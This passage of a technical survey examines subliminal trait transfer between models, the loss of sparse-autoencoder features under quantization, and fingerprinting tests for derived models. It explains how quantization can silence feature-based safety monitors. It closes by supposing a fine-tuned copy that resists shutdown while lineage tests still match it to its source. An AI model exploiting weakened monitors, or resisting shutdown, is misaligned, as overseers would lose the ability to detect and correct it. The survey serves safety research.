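The account also explains why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the animal's direction never produced a preference for it, and students didn't learn the preference from numbers either. A steering direction affects numbers in ways specific to the model. When the team steered OLMo towards a trait, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had generated with the same trait. Blank and colleagues took this to be why subliminal learning does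 not work between different models.

### Transfer without shared weights

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can work between different models, although the effect is usually much weaker. They did thousands of training runs with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For each combination, they counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

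| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among these |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

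All of these counts were far above chance. Transfer also occurred between OLMo models that differed in both starting weights and training corpus. Transfer therefore does not require the teacher and student to share starting weights, data, size or architecture, but at least in Pythia, a preference transfers much more strongly when they are the same model. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

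A student can pick up part of its teacher's preference from how common certain numbers are, even if the order of the numbers carries no information. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher started a sequence with each number, then generated new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept 40–92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

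Transfer between different models was more consistent in on-policy distillation. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the student learned more from the other model than from a biased copy of its own base model. But the signal is less hidden here, because the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including "bear", even if the text never contains the word.

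When the team limited training to the teacher's top-ranked tokens and removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply within a model, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Filtering the text for mentions of a trait therefore gives little protection if the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities.

### Inheritance that feature matching may miss

In these experiments, the student probably had a feature for owls or bears before it learned to prefer them. A crosscoder that compares the student before and after training could find equal decoder lengths for that feature in both versions and correctly classify it as shared. The inherited trait would then be a change in how strongly or how often the feature is active. Decoder norm shares can't detect this change, although the swap readout might.

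Even the swap readout could miss a shift that is the same on every token. Suppose a model's activations on three tokens are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0, 0.5) to each. Yu and colleagues subtract each model's average activation before training their crosscoders, which would make these two sets of activations identical. Without that step, a crosscoder can still absorb the shift into the constant offset it learns for each model. Either way, the dictionary would show no change, even though the shift might be what steers the student towards the trait.

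The simplest remedy is to compare the average activations themselves, as Blank and colleagues did. This requires the model that the student started from, because activations from models with unrelated axes can't be meaningfully subtracted. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, one could subtract Qwen's average from the student's. The difference would include everything that changed during fine-tuning, from answer format to any preference that came from R1. To isolate a particular trait, one would need a control student with the same starting weights, trained on answers to the same prompts from a teacher without that trait.

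## How quantization changes a model's features

Quantized copies are the easiest case for feature matching. A copy has the same architecture and tokenizer as its source, and its activations have the same axes unless someone rotated the weights before rounding them, as QuaRot does. Researchers can therefore apply the source's sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the copy unchanged. Feature 17 in the source is then feature 17 in the copy, and differences between training seeds don't affect the match.

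### Rounding to 8 and 4 bits

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. For b bits, it replaces each weight w with

ŵ = s · round(w / s), where s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

The maximum runs over all the weights that feed the same output, so the largest of them sets the spacing s for the rest. Suppose an output has four weights:

| Original | 8 bits (s = 0.005) | 4 bits (s = 0.091) |
| --- | --- | --- |
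| 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| 0.237 | 0.235 | 0.272 |
| −0.112 | −0.110 | −0.091 |
| 0.031 | 0.030 | 0 |

With all four inputs at 1, the output is 0.791 with the original weights, 0.790 at 8 bits and 0.816 at 4 bits. Some of the errors cancel in the sum. But if only the fourth input is active, 4-bit quantization reduces the output to zero.

### The frozen-dictionary test

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured what this kind of rounding does to the features of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan took a public SAE for one layer of each model (layer 4 of Pythia, layer 12 of Gemma) and ran the original and the rounded model on the same 200,000 or 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The same SAE then encoded both sets of activations. If zⱼ(t) and z′ⱼ(t) are the activities of feature j on token t in the two models, the feature's score is

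cⱼ = corr(zⱼ(t), z′ⱼ(t))

A feature counts as surviving if its correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. Duan included only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, which left 5,688 for Pythia and 7,144 of 16,384 for Gemma. As a check, comparing the original model with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature.

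The table also shows the change in perplexity, the exponential of a model's average prediction loss (lower is better).

| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
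| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Moderate rounding mostly blurs features rather than destroying them. At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features were degraded but none were damaged.

These percentages describe one layer rather than a whole model. At layer 2 of Pythia, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. Rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer, which may explain some of the gap, but the two layers' dictionaries also differ.

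### What a correlation of 0.9 allows

Suppose rounding simply added independent noise to a feature's activity. If the noise has v times the variance of the feature itself, then

c = 1/√(1 + v), so v = 1/c² − 1

A correlation of 0.9 therefore allows noise with about 23% of the feature's variance. Duan also varied the threshold for Pythia at 6 bits, which shows how much the headline figure depends on it:

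| Threshold | Noise allowed | Features surviving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 56% | 80.1% |
| 0.85 | 38% | 73.1% |
| 0.90 | 23% | 62.4% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 44.4% |

Real rounding errors do not always behave like independent noise. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) examines the rounding of activations to 4 bits. A few very large activations widen the gaps between rounding levels, so many smaller activations become zero. This deletes part of the signal and harms a model's ability to retrieve information from its context far more than random noise of the same size does. After a full rotation, which spreads out the large values, the error behaves much more like noise. A feature with a correlation of 0.9 could therefore be slightly noisy everywhere, or accurate when strongly active and missing when weakly active.

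Correlation also doesn't measure changes in scale. If a feature is active at exactly half its former strength on every token, its correlation with the original is still 1. But if its peak drops from 8 to 4, a monitor that raises an alarm at 5 would never go off.

### When perplexity improves but features degrade

Quantizing Gemma to 7 bits improved its perplexity by 5.6%, even though 18.7% of its features degraded. Duan repeated the measurement on five random samples of text and found an improvement every time. With a longer context, the 6-bit model's perplexity was also 3.5% better than the original's, although only about half of the features had survived.

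The improvement may be an artifact of the set-up. The unrounded Gemma model had a perplexity of 459 on blocks of 256 tokens and 46 with the longer context, both extremely high. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 7.9 for Qwen3-4B on text from the same collection. For Gemma-2-2B, they also put a beginning-of-text token at the start of every window, and leaving out that token might explain Duan's high figures. If the model wasn't running normally, a small disturbance could have improved its predictions by accident, and the survival rates might also differ in normal use.

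Pythia also supports the more general claim, though less strongly than Gemma and without an improvement in perplexity. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by only 2.3%, while 13.7% of its features degraded.

### Which features survive

To predict whether a feature would survive quantization to 6 bits, Duan used how often it was active in the original model, its average and peak activity there, and the ratio of peak to average. The predictions ranked a surviving feature above a non-surviving one 92% of the time for Pythia and 97% for Gemma.

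A feature's peak activity was the best single predictor of whether it survived quantization. In Gemma, 5% of the features in the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. This is probably because rounding disturbs all directions to some extent, and only strong features stand out above the disturbance.

Pruning affects nearly the same features as rounding. Duan set the smallest 16–18% of weights to zero, which raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did, and compared the features that failed to survive each method. The overlap (features in both sets divided by features in either) was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma, compared with about 0.24 and 0.37 for unrelated sets of the same sizes. Gemma's overlap is close to the maximum possible, given that pruning affected more features than rounding. Pruning degraded or damaged almost every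 feature that rounding degraded. Fragility therefore seems to depend more on the feature than on the compression method.

### Studies of pruned models

Two earlier studies of pruning were more optimistic about reusing a dictionary. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the targeted weights from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, a method that multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest results. At layer 12 of the pruned Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance, compared with 88.3% for a new SAE trained on the pruned model. They concluded that retraining may be unnecessary, but left quantization to future work.

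In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested both frozen and retrained SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For retrained SAEs, they counted a feature as surviving if it and its counterpart were each other's nearest neighbours and had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Study | Change to Gemma-2-2B | Dictionary | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
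| Duan | Rounding to 6 bits | Frozen | 51% of features survive |
| Gupte and colleagues | Wanda, 50% of weights removed | Frozen | 87% of variance explained |
| Borobia and colleagues | Wanda, 50% of weights removed | Frozen | 63% of variance explained (73% before pruning) |
| Borobia and colleagues | Wanda, 30% of weights removed | Retrained | 79% of features survive |
| Borobia and colleagues | Smallest 30% of weights removed | Retrained | 21% of features survive |

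The first two rows don't contradict each other, because a dictionary can reconstruct an activation well from a different combination of features. High explained variance shows that the dictionary still covers the activation space, but not that a given feature is active on the same tokens as before. The two results for frozen SAEs on Wanda-pruned models differ more than expected. Borobia and colleagues already had a lower score before pruning, so differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap.

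The survival rates for retrained SAEs are hard to interpret. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1–4% of their features, yet SAEs for the original and the pruned model shared up to 84%. The team take this contrast as evidence that they measured a real effect of pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, apparently for both models. If so, both SAEs started from the same directions, which may have inflated the match rate.

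This could also explain their most surprising finding, that rarely active features survive best. When they removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15% of the most frequent fifth did. A rarely active feature gets few updates in training, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs. However, Duan used a frozen dictionary, which rules out this explanation, and also found that frequently active features fare worse. The pattern may therefore be real even if the retrained SAEs exaggerate it.

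The team also report that surviving features matter no more to the output than lost ones. Removing a feature changed the output by almost the same amount in both groups, with differences of at most 1.2%. This is weak evidence, because the team compared the original output with the output after replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. The reconstruction error alone changes the output and could easily hide the effect of a single feature.

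### Would a retrained dictionary be fairer?

A frozen dictionary can make an intact feature look degraded if the feature's direction has moved. Suppose two independent, equally strong features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the quantized copy rotates both by 30 degrees. The frozen detector for the first feature now outputs 0.87 times that feature minus 0.5 times the other. This output has a correlation of only 0.87 with the original reading, so the feature counts as degraded. A detector rotated by the same 30 degrees would still read it perfectly.

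Retraining an SAE on the copy would let the dictionary follow the rotation, but it introduces a new problem. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) left GPT-2 unchanged and compressed only the stored activations used to train SAEs. Yeung then compared a frozen SAE's readings with those of SAEs retrained from the same seed. The table shows how many features had a correlation above 0.9.

| Change to the stored activations | Frozen SAE | Retrained SAE |
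| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Smallest possible change to one value in a million | 100% | 70.5% |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 100% | 60.6% |
| 4 bits, after rescaling and rotation | 100% | 37.7% |
| 4 bits, plain rounding | 36.7% | 15.6% |
| None, but a new seed | – | 23.0% |

A retrained SAE can lose nearly 30% of its features after a change of no practical importance. Most of these features had shifted rather than vanished, since lowering the matching threshold to 0.7 raised the share of features matched from 70.5% to 89.8%. Yeung therefore recommends comparing a retrained SAE with one retrained on identical data and one retrained with a new seed. By that standard, plain 4-bit rounding preserves fewer features than a change of seed does, while the more careful 4-bit method preserves more.

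Results are steadier for features that reappear with every seed. Of 774 such features, 96% survived 16-bit rounding, 89% survived the careful 4-bit method and 59% survived the plain one. Running the same test on a model with quantized weights would be a good way to learn how many of Duan's degraded features had only rotated. Fitting a stitching map from the copy's activations to the original's before applying the frozen SAE would take less compute.

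### Evidence from 4-bit models in use

Duan's 4-bit results probably overstate the damage in the 4-bit models that people run. Duan used one spacing for all the weights of an output and didn't compensate for the errors. Methods used in deployment, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample data to limit the damage, and Duan didn't test them.

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its 4-bit and 2-bit GPTQ copies. On facts that the original model recalled correctly and the 4-bit copy got wrong, the 50 main directions of the copy's activations still overlapped with the original's by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting the original's activation at the last token of the fact's subject made the right answer much more likely, so the copy's later layers still worked. At 2 bits, the overlap was close to zero and the same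 repair failed. This is good evidence that 4-bit GPTQ keeps the overall structure of the activations, but those 50 directions contain over 90% of the variance, so many weak features could degrade without affecting the overlap score.

Steering directions also stay largely intact after quantization. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed directions for sentiment and reasoning length separately at each precision in four models with 7–9 billion parameters, using the bitsandbytes library's 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.989–0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945–0.990 at 4 bits. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) found that steering maps fitted on the original model still steered its 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Switching to a 4-bit copy changed the maps' average effect two to four times as much as refitting the maps on the original model did.

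These results are compatible with Duan's. A steering direction is computed from averages over texts, so errors that vary from text to text largely cancel. Duan's test compares individual tokens, so the errors remain. A quantized copy could therefore respond normally to steering while a monitor that reads the same direction token by token gets noisier.

A quantized copy can preserve a feature's direction and still be less capable. Without steering, Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5% when it was quantized to 4 bits, while the other three models lost two to five percentage points. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that the number of dead neurons hardly changes in 4-bit and 8-bit models, but this count doesn't show whether the active neurons still respond to the same inputs.

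### Rare knowledge and rare features

Quantization seems to be especially damaging to rare knowledge. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations to 4 bits with well-chosen settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, but accuracy on factual questions answered without reference material fell by 10–23%. The quantized models lost facts six to eight times as often when none of the other tested models could recall them as when all of the others could.

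Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 models in GGUF, a format many people use to run models on their own computers. They had each model define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. A common 4-bit version (Q4_K_M) caused no clear damage to models with at least a billion parameters. At about 2.6 bits, models with fewer than two billion parameters lost 20–67% of their correct definitions, although they could usually still use the words in sentences. One such model used "dirge" fluently but responded that it was not an English word. Perplexity did not reliably indicate the size of the loss, since it rose by 47.6% in a model that lost 43.6% of its definitions and by 44.7% in one that lost only 3.6%.

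This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that rare features survive better, because "rare" means different things in the two cases. Duan excluded every feature active on fewer than one token in a thousand. On Wikipedia text, a feature for an obscure word, or for instructions on making a particular weapon, would normally be active far less often than that. Duan's survival rates therefore don't cover the features that a safety team may care about most.

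### Same lineage, different readings

Duan made a 6-bit copy of Gemma by rounding the original's weights, so the copy's lineage is certain. Its perplexity is within 4% of the original's, but almost half of the tested features have correlations below 0.9, so it fails a strict test of feature fidelity. The copy may still have those features, since all of them kept a correlation of at least 0.5 and some may only have rotated.

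Someone who relies on a single monitor can test it directly, without knowing what share of all features survive quantization. They can run the original model and the quantized copy on texts that activate the monitored feature, including rare cases, and compare the strength and correlation of the readings. If the copy's readings are weaker but still correlate well with the original's, lowering the alarm threshold may be enough. If the correlation has fallen, they can refit the monitor on the copy's activations and test it on new texts.

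## Using similarity evidence to judge whether two models are the same

Someone who finds an unfamiliar model online has to infer its origin from how closely it resembles a known model and decide how much resemblance is enough.

### From a score to a judgment

To interpret a similarity score of 0.8 between two models, one needs a specific claim to test, such as that the suspect model started from the source model's weights. One also needs a null hypothesis that describes the situation if the claim is false, such as that both models started from independent random weights. Scores above a chosen threshold count as evidence against the null hypothesis. A good threshold gives a high detection rate (the share of derived models that score above it) and a low false-alarm rate (the share of unrelated models that do).

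In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey ways to trace models, datasets and texts. They treat every method as a procedure for accepting or rejecting a claim, and they recommend reporting its detection rate at a fixed maximum false-alarm rate. Otherwise a researcher can detect every derived model by setting the threshold very low.

Some tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 0.01 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A similarity score like CKA doesn't come with a false-alarm rate, so researchers have to measure it on models they know to be unrelated.

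Even low error rates can mislead when derived models are rare. As an illustration, suppose a developer checks 1,000 models, 10 of which derive from its own. The test detects 95% of derived models and falsely flags 1% of the others. On average it flags 9.5 derived models and 9.9 unrelated ones (1% of 990), so the probability that a flagged model is derived is only

9.5 / (9.5 + 9.9) = 0.49

If the developer had already suspected one particular model and put the probability that it was derived at 50%, the same result would raise that probability to 99%.

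### CKA as a fingerprint

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed using CKA between two models' activations to identify derived models. The method runs 200 questions about common misconceptions through both models, which can have different widths. With Llama-2-7b as the source, CKA averaged 0.96 across layers for derived models, including a 4-bit copy, and 0.24 for unrelated models. At layer 18, which the team used for later experiments, the averages were 0.997 and 0.22. Llemma, a mathematics model made by training a descendant of Llama-2-7b on hundreds of billions of further tokens, still scored 0.996.

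*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested REEF on more source models and got a much worse result. It compared the base and chat-tuned versions of seven source models with 56 candidates, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With a threshold of 0.5, REEF flagged every pair as related. The unrelated pairs had an average score of 0.73. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) also reports that REEF often mistakes independent models for derived ones.

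Part of the problem is that width inflates CKA. For n inputs and two tables of unrelated random numbers with d columns each, the score is roughly

d / (d + n)

With 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, this is 0.976, exactly what Tang and colleagues measured. A corrected version of CKA reduced it to 0.001. But on 14 real models, the same correction lowered the average for unrelated pairs only from 0.72 to 0.65, so most of the similarity was real. Training seems to produce much of that similarity. The seven base models averaged 0.69 with each other on corrected CKA, compared with 0.46 for copies with random weights.

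A higher threshold would help, but it could not separate all the pairs, because the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own chat-tuned version (0.674).

The two teams' averages for unrelated models, 0.22 and 0.73, are surprisingly far apart, since both teams used layer 18 and 200 questions from the same dataset. The gap might be because they compared different models, or because of details such as which token's activation they used. A threshold that works in one set-up may therefore fail in another.

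### Following activations through the layers

Tang and colleagues propose an alternative, TrFP, which measures how activations change from layer to layer. For each of 200 prompts, it records the last token's activation before the first layer (h₀) and after every layer (h₁, h₂ and so on). Three numbers describe what layer l does, counting from zero:

ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁

eₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

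Here ρ is the size of a layer's change relative to the activation it received, δ is the change in ρ from the previous layer, and e is the straight-line distance from the starting point. Suppose one layer moves an activation from (3, 4) to (3, 0) and the next moves it to (3, 3). The first layer's ρ is 4/5, or 0.8. The second layer's ρ is 3/3, or 1, so its δ is 0.2. Its e is 1 because the two moves largely cancel.

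At each layer, TrFP subtracts the average over all prompts and rescales the three numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity between the two models' triples for each prompt and averages over prompts and layers. Rotating or renumbering a model's axes doesn't affect the score, because it preserves lengths and distances.

The table shows the error rates at a threshold of 0.5 for TrFP and five older methods.

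| Method | What it compares | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCS | Weights, entry by entry | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that renumbering leaves unchanged | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Activations | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Responses along concept directions | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | Changes between layers | 100% | 0% |

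PCS could not process the quantized copies, so its figures leave them out.

Using the same threshold for every method is unfair to some of them. On AttnDiff, related pairs averaged 0.99 and unrelated pairs 0.75, so a threshold of 0.9 might have worked well. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, which would avoid this problem.

TrFP's perfect result on 672 pairs is also less certain than it would be if the pairs were independent. With 672 independent trials and no false alarm, one could be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 0.45%. But the pairs come from only seven families, which form 21 combinations, and models from one family tend to behave alike. Twenty-one independent trials without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, which could mean about 130 false matches in the search through 1,000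 models.

TrFP kept scores well above the threshold after several kinds of modification:

| Modification | Models compared with their sources | TrFP score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Six descendants of Llama-2-7b | Above 0.999 |
| Pruning, some with further training | Six smaller versions of Llama-2-7b | 0.88–1.00 |
| GPTQ quantization | Copies of three models | 0.83–0.92 |
| Merging | One model made from three others | 0.80–0.81 |

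The paper does not give the bit width of the GPTQ copies. They score lower than Llemma, even though quantization is meant to preserve a model's abilities and Llemma's extra training deliberately changed them. The sources differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a TrFP score is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

### Exact p-values from the order of neurons

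Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the arbitrary numbering of neurons as evidence of a common origin. If two models started from independent random weights, neuron 17 in one has no special connection to neuron 17 in the other. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its source's numbering, because training changes neurons without reordering them. The test needs both models' weights and has three steps:

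1. In each feed-forward layer, pair the neurons of the two models one to one so that the total cosine similarity of their weights is as high as possible.
2. Measure how closely the partners' numbers follow the original order.
3. Convert the result to a p-value and combine the p-values of all layers.

If the layer has h neurons and neuron i is paired with neuron m(i), step 2 computes the rank correlation

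r = 1 − 6 Σ(i − m(i))² / (h(h² − 1))

With five neurons, if only neurons 2 and 3 swap places, the sum is 2 and r is 0.9. For unrelated models, every pairing order is equally likely, whatever data they learned from, provided the initialization and training treat all neurons in a layer alike. So r tends to be near zero for such models, the p-value is exact, and the false-alarm rate is known without testing any unrelated models.

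Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The models in 69 pairs had common ancestry, and the test detected all 69 with extremely small p-values. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is descended from Llama-2-7b, but its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama-2-7b's than those of two independently trained models did.

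Renumbering the neurons defeats this test, so the team devised another that handles renumbering and models with different architectures. In many language models, each feed-forward neuron multiplies two signals computed with separate weights. The test pairs the neurons of the two models by one signal, pairs them again by the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If neuron 17 in one model corresponds to neuron 940 in the other, both signals should pair them. For unrelated models, the pairings should agree only by chance.

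The result of this test behaved like a p-value, though no proof guarantees that it is one. Its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across the 141 independent pairs, and were near zero for all the related pairs. The team also used the test on individual layers to work out which layers of Llama-3.1-8B Meta had kept when pruning it to make Llama-3.2-3B.

A harder check used two OLMo models trained on the same data, starting from different random weights. The values were 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.03 after 18 billion. The team conclude that there were no false positives. The decline could be chance, but the experiment would be worth continuing because the public OLMo models are trained on trillions of tokens.

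Neither test can tell an ancestor from a descendant, or either of these from two models with a common ancestor. The 21 models also included no quantized copies. There is a mathematical reason to expect tests based on weights to tolerate light rounding. SELF, for example, uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. If rounding changes a matrix M by E, then

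|σᵢ(M + E) − σᵢ(M)| ≤ ‖E‖

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value and ‖E‖ is the most that E can stretch a vector of length 1. Small rounding errors can therefore cause only small changes in the fingerprint.

### Tests that need only a model's outputs

A developer often can't inspect a suspect model's weights or activations because the model runs on someone else's servers. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the fact that language models tend to remember recent training data better than older data. They measure the log-probabilities that the suspect model assigns to passages from the training data of the developer's model, and correlate them with the order in which that model was trained on the passages. To reduce noise, they subtract the log-probabilities that an independent model assigns to the same passages.

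If the developer shuffled the training data, an unrelated model should not systematically assign higher probability to the later passages, so this p-value is exact too. The correlations are small, about 0.001 to 0.1, but the test can use many passages. With a million, a correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

The team tested about 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of roughly 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. At a threshold of 10⁻⁸, a search through 1,000 models would almost certainly produce no false match. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test's main limitation is that it requires the order of the training data, which most developers don't publish.

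Identifying a model is harder with only a sample of its text. One version of the test looks for phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another compares how probable the text is under the source model and under copies that saw the data in a different order during the last stretch of training. For very small models trained on children's stories, this second version needed only 320 tokens to reach a p-value below 0.001, but it lost its statistical power once fine-tuning used 1% as many documents as the original training.

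Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, don't need the training data. They use about 300 specially optimized prompts on which the source slightly prefers one word to another, and count how often the suspect has the same preference. The threshold comes from unrelated models:

threshold = mean agreement + z × standard deviation

If unrelated models agreed on 55% of prompts, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a z of 3 would set the threshold at 70%. The team tested five source models with 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized versions. The ranges cover the five sources:

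| Access to the suspect model | Fine-tuned models detected | Quantized models detected | Highest false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 90–97% | 88–96% | 0.6% |
| Text only | 87–96% | 81–98% | 1.5% |

These are the most useful error rates for quantized copies, although the team doesn't break them down by number of bits. Fine-tuned models that the test missed had often lost much of their general ability. In the search through 1,000 models, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would give about 15 false matches.

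Deliberate disguise weakens some of these tests, so a negative result is weaker evidence when someone had a reason to hide a model's origin.

### A student built on a different base model

The tests give the most conflicting results on distilled students, partly because they use different null hypotheses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen started from Qwen's weights and was trained on text from R1. Zhu and colleagues define independence by starting weights, so by their definition this student is related to Qwen but independent of R1, and a test that found no link to R1 would be correct.

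The origin of DistilGPT2's weights was uncertain, but its attention heads match those in the same positions in GPT-2, which suggests that it started with copies of GPT-2's layers. Zhu and colleagues applied the test that uses two pairings to the first feed-forward layers of these two models and got a p-value of about 10⁻⁶³. This is strong evidence that the weights have a common origin, whatever DistilGPT2 later learned from GPT-2's outputs.

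By contrast, Kuditipudi and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the suspect model is independent of the source's whole training run. This hypothesis is false for a student trained on the source's outputs, even if the student has its own starting weights. In principle, such a student could inherit a faint trace of the source's training order through those outputs, but their main experiments include no distilled student.

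REEF comes closest to testing a student with several teachers. FuseLLM started from Llama-2-7b and learned from the combined output probabilities of Llama-2-7b, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its similarity score was 0.9996 with Llama-2-7b, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, and Zhang and colleagues count all three sources as identified.

The two lower scores don't support this. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so the score of 0.9996 between FuseLLM and Llama-2-7b means they are only 1.6 degrees apart. FuseLLM and OpenLLaMA are 47.8 degrees apart, so Llama-2-7b and OpenLLaMA must be between 46.2 and 49.4 degrees apart. On the same prompts and layer, Llama-2-7b would therefore score between 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA, about the same as FuseLLM's 0.67, even though it learned nothing from OpenLLaMA. Elsewhere the paper describes the similarity between Llama-2-7b and OpenLLaMA as low, so its settings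 may have varied, but either way the 0.67 is not evidence of distillation.

Tang and colleagues include a distilled model in each of their seven families and count it as related, presumably because it started from the family's weights. They don't name the teachers, so the experiment can't show whether TrFP connects a student to a teacher from another family. Hu and colleagues include the smallest R1-distilled Qwen model as one of their five sources but don't report a comparison with R1.

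Liu and colleagues note that weight-based fingerprints are typically weak after distillation. This is a flaw only if the claim being tested covers models trained on another model's outputs. No test described here has a published detection rate for student models whose only connection to the source is its outputs.

### Different verdicts on the same model

A derived model can count as the same model as its source by lineage but not by behaviour or internal features. The table compares each derived model with its source or teacher. "No study" means that none of the research discussed here has made that comparison.

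| Derived model | Lineage | Behaviour | Internal features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tune | Same; several tests detect it reliably | Changed on purpose | Mostly the same, with some new or altered features |
| 8-bit copy | Same; **no study** of error rates for 8 bits alone | Usually very close | Mostly the same in the layers tested |
| 4-bit copy | Same; **no study** of error rates for 4 bits alone | Often close, but some abilities suffer | Badly affected by simple rounding; **no study** of individual features after GPTQ or AWQ |
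| Student with the same base model as its teacher | Common ancestor; tests can't show who taught whom | Imitated to varying degrees | Nearly the same in one experiment |
| Language-model student on another architecture | Separate weights; **no study** of error rates for finding the teacher | Imitated to varying degrees | **No study** with sparse dictionaries |

The 8-bit copy comes closest to being the same model in every sense. Whether the 4-bit copy counts as the same model depends on how it was made and what it will be used for. A licence on the weights would still apply to it, but a monitor that reads one weak feature might no longer work.

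Lineage tests can mislead when a student and its supposed teacher share a base model. If both are fine-tuned versions of Qwen, for example, a test would find them related even if the student had never seen the teacher's outputs. A positive result is therefore evidence for a licence claim by Qwen's developer, but not for one by the teacher's developer.

A student with a different architecture could in principle behave like its teacher in every test someone runs and still share no weights with it. It is unknown whether its features would also come to resemble the teacher's, as those of Kang and Kim's image classifiers did.

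### Carrying a guarantee over to a derived model

Suppose a laboratory has shown that a model accepts being shut down. A lineage test can't show whether a model derived from it does too, because the test is designed to be unaffected by most changes to a model. For example, TrFP scores stayed above 0.999 after hundreds of billions of tokens of extra training. If someone fine-tuned the model to resist shutdown, its score would probably also stay near 1, which would correctly indicate its origin even though it no longer accepted shutdown.

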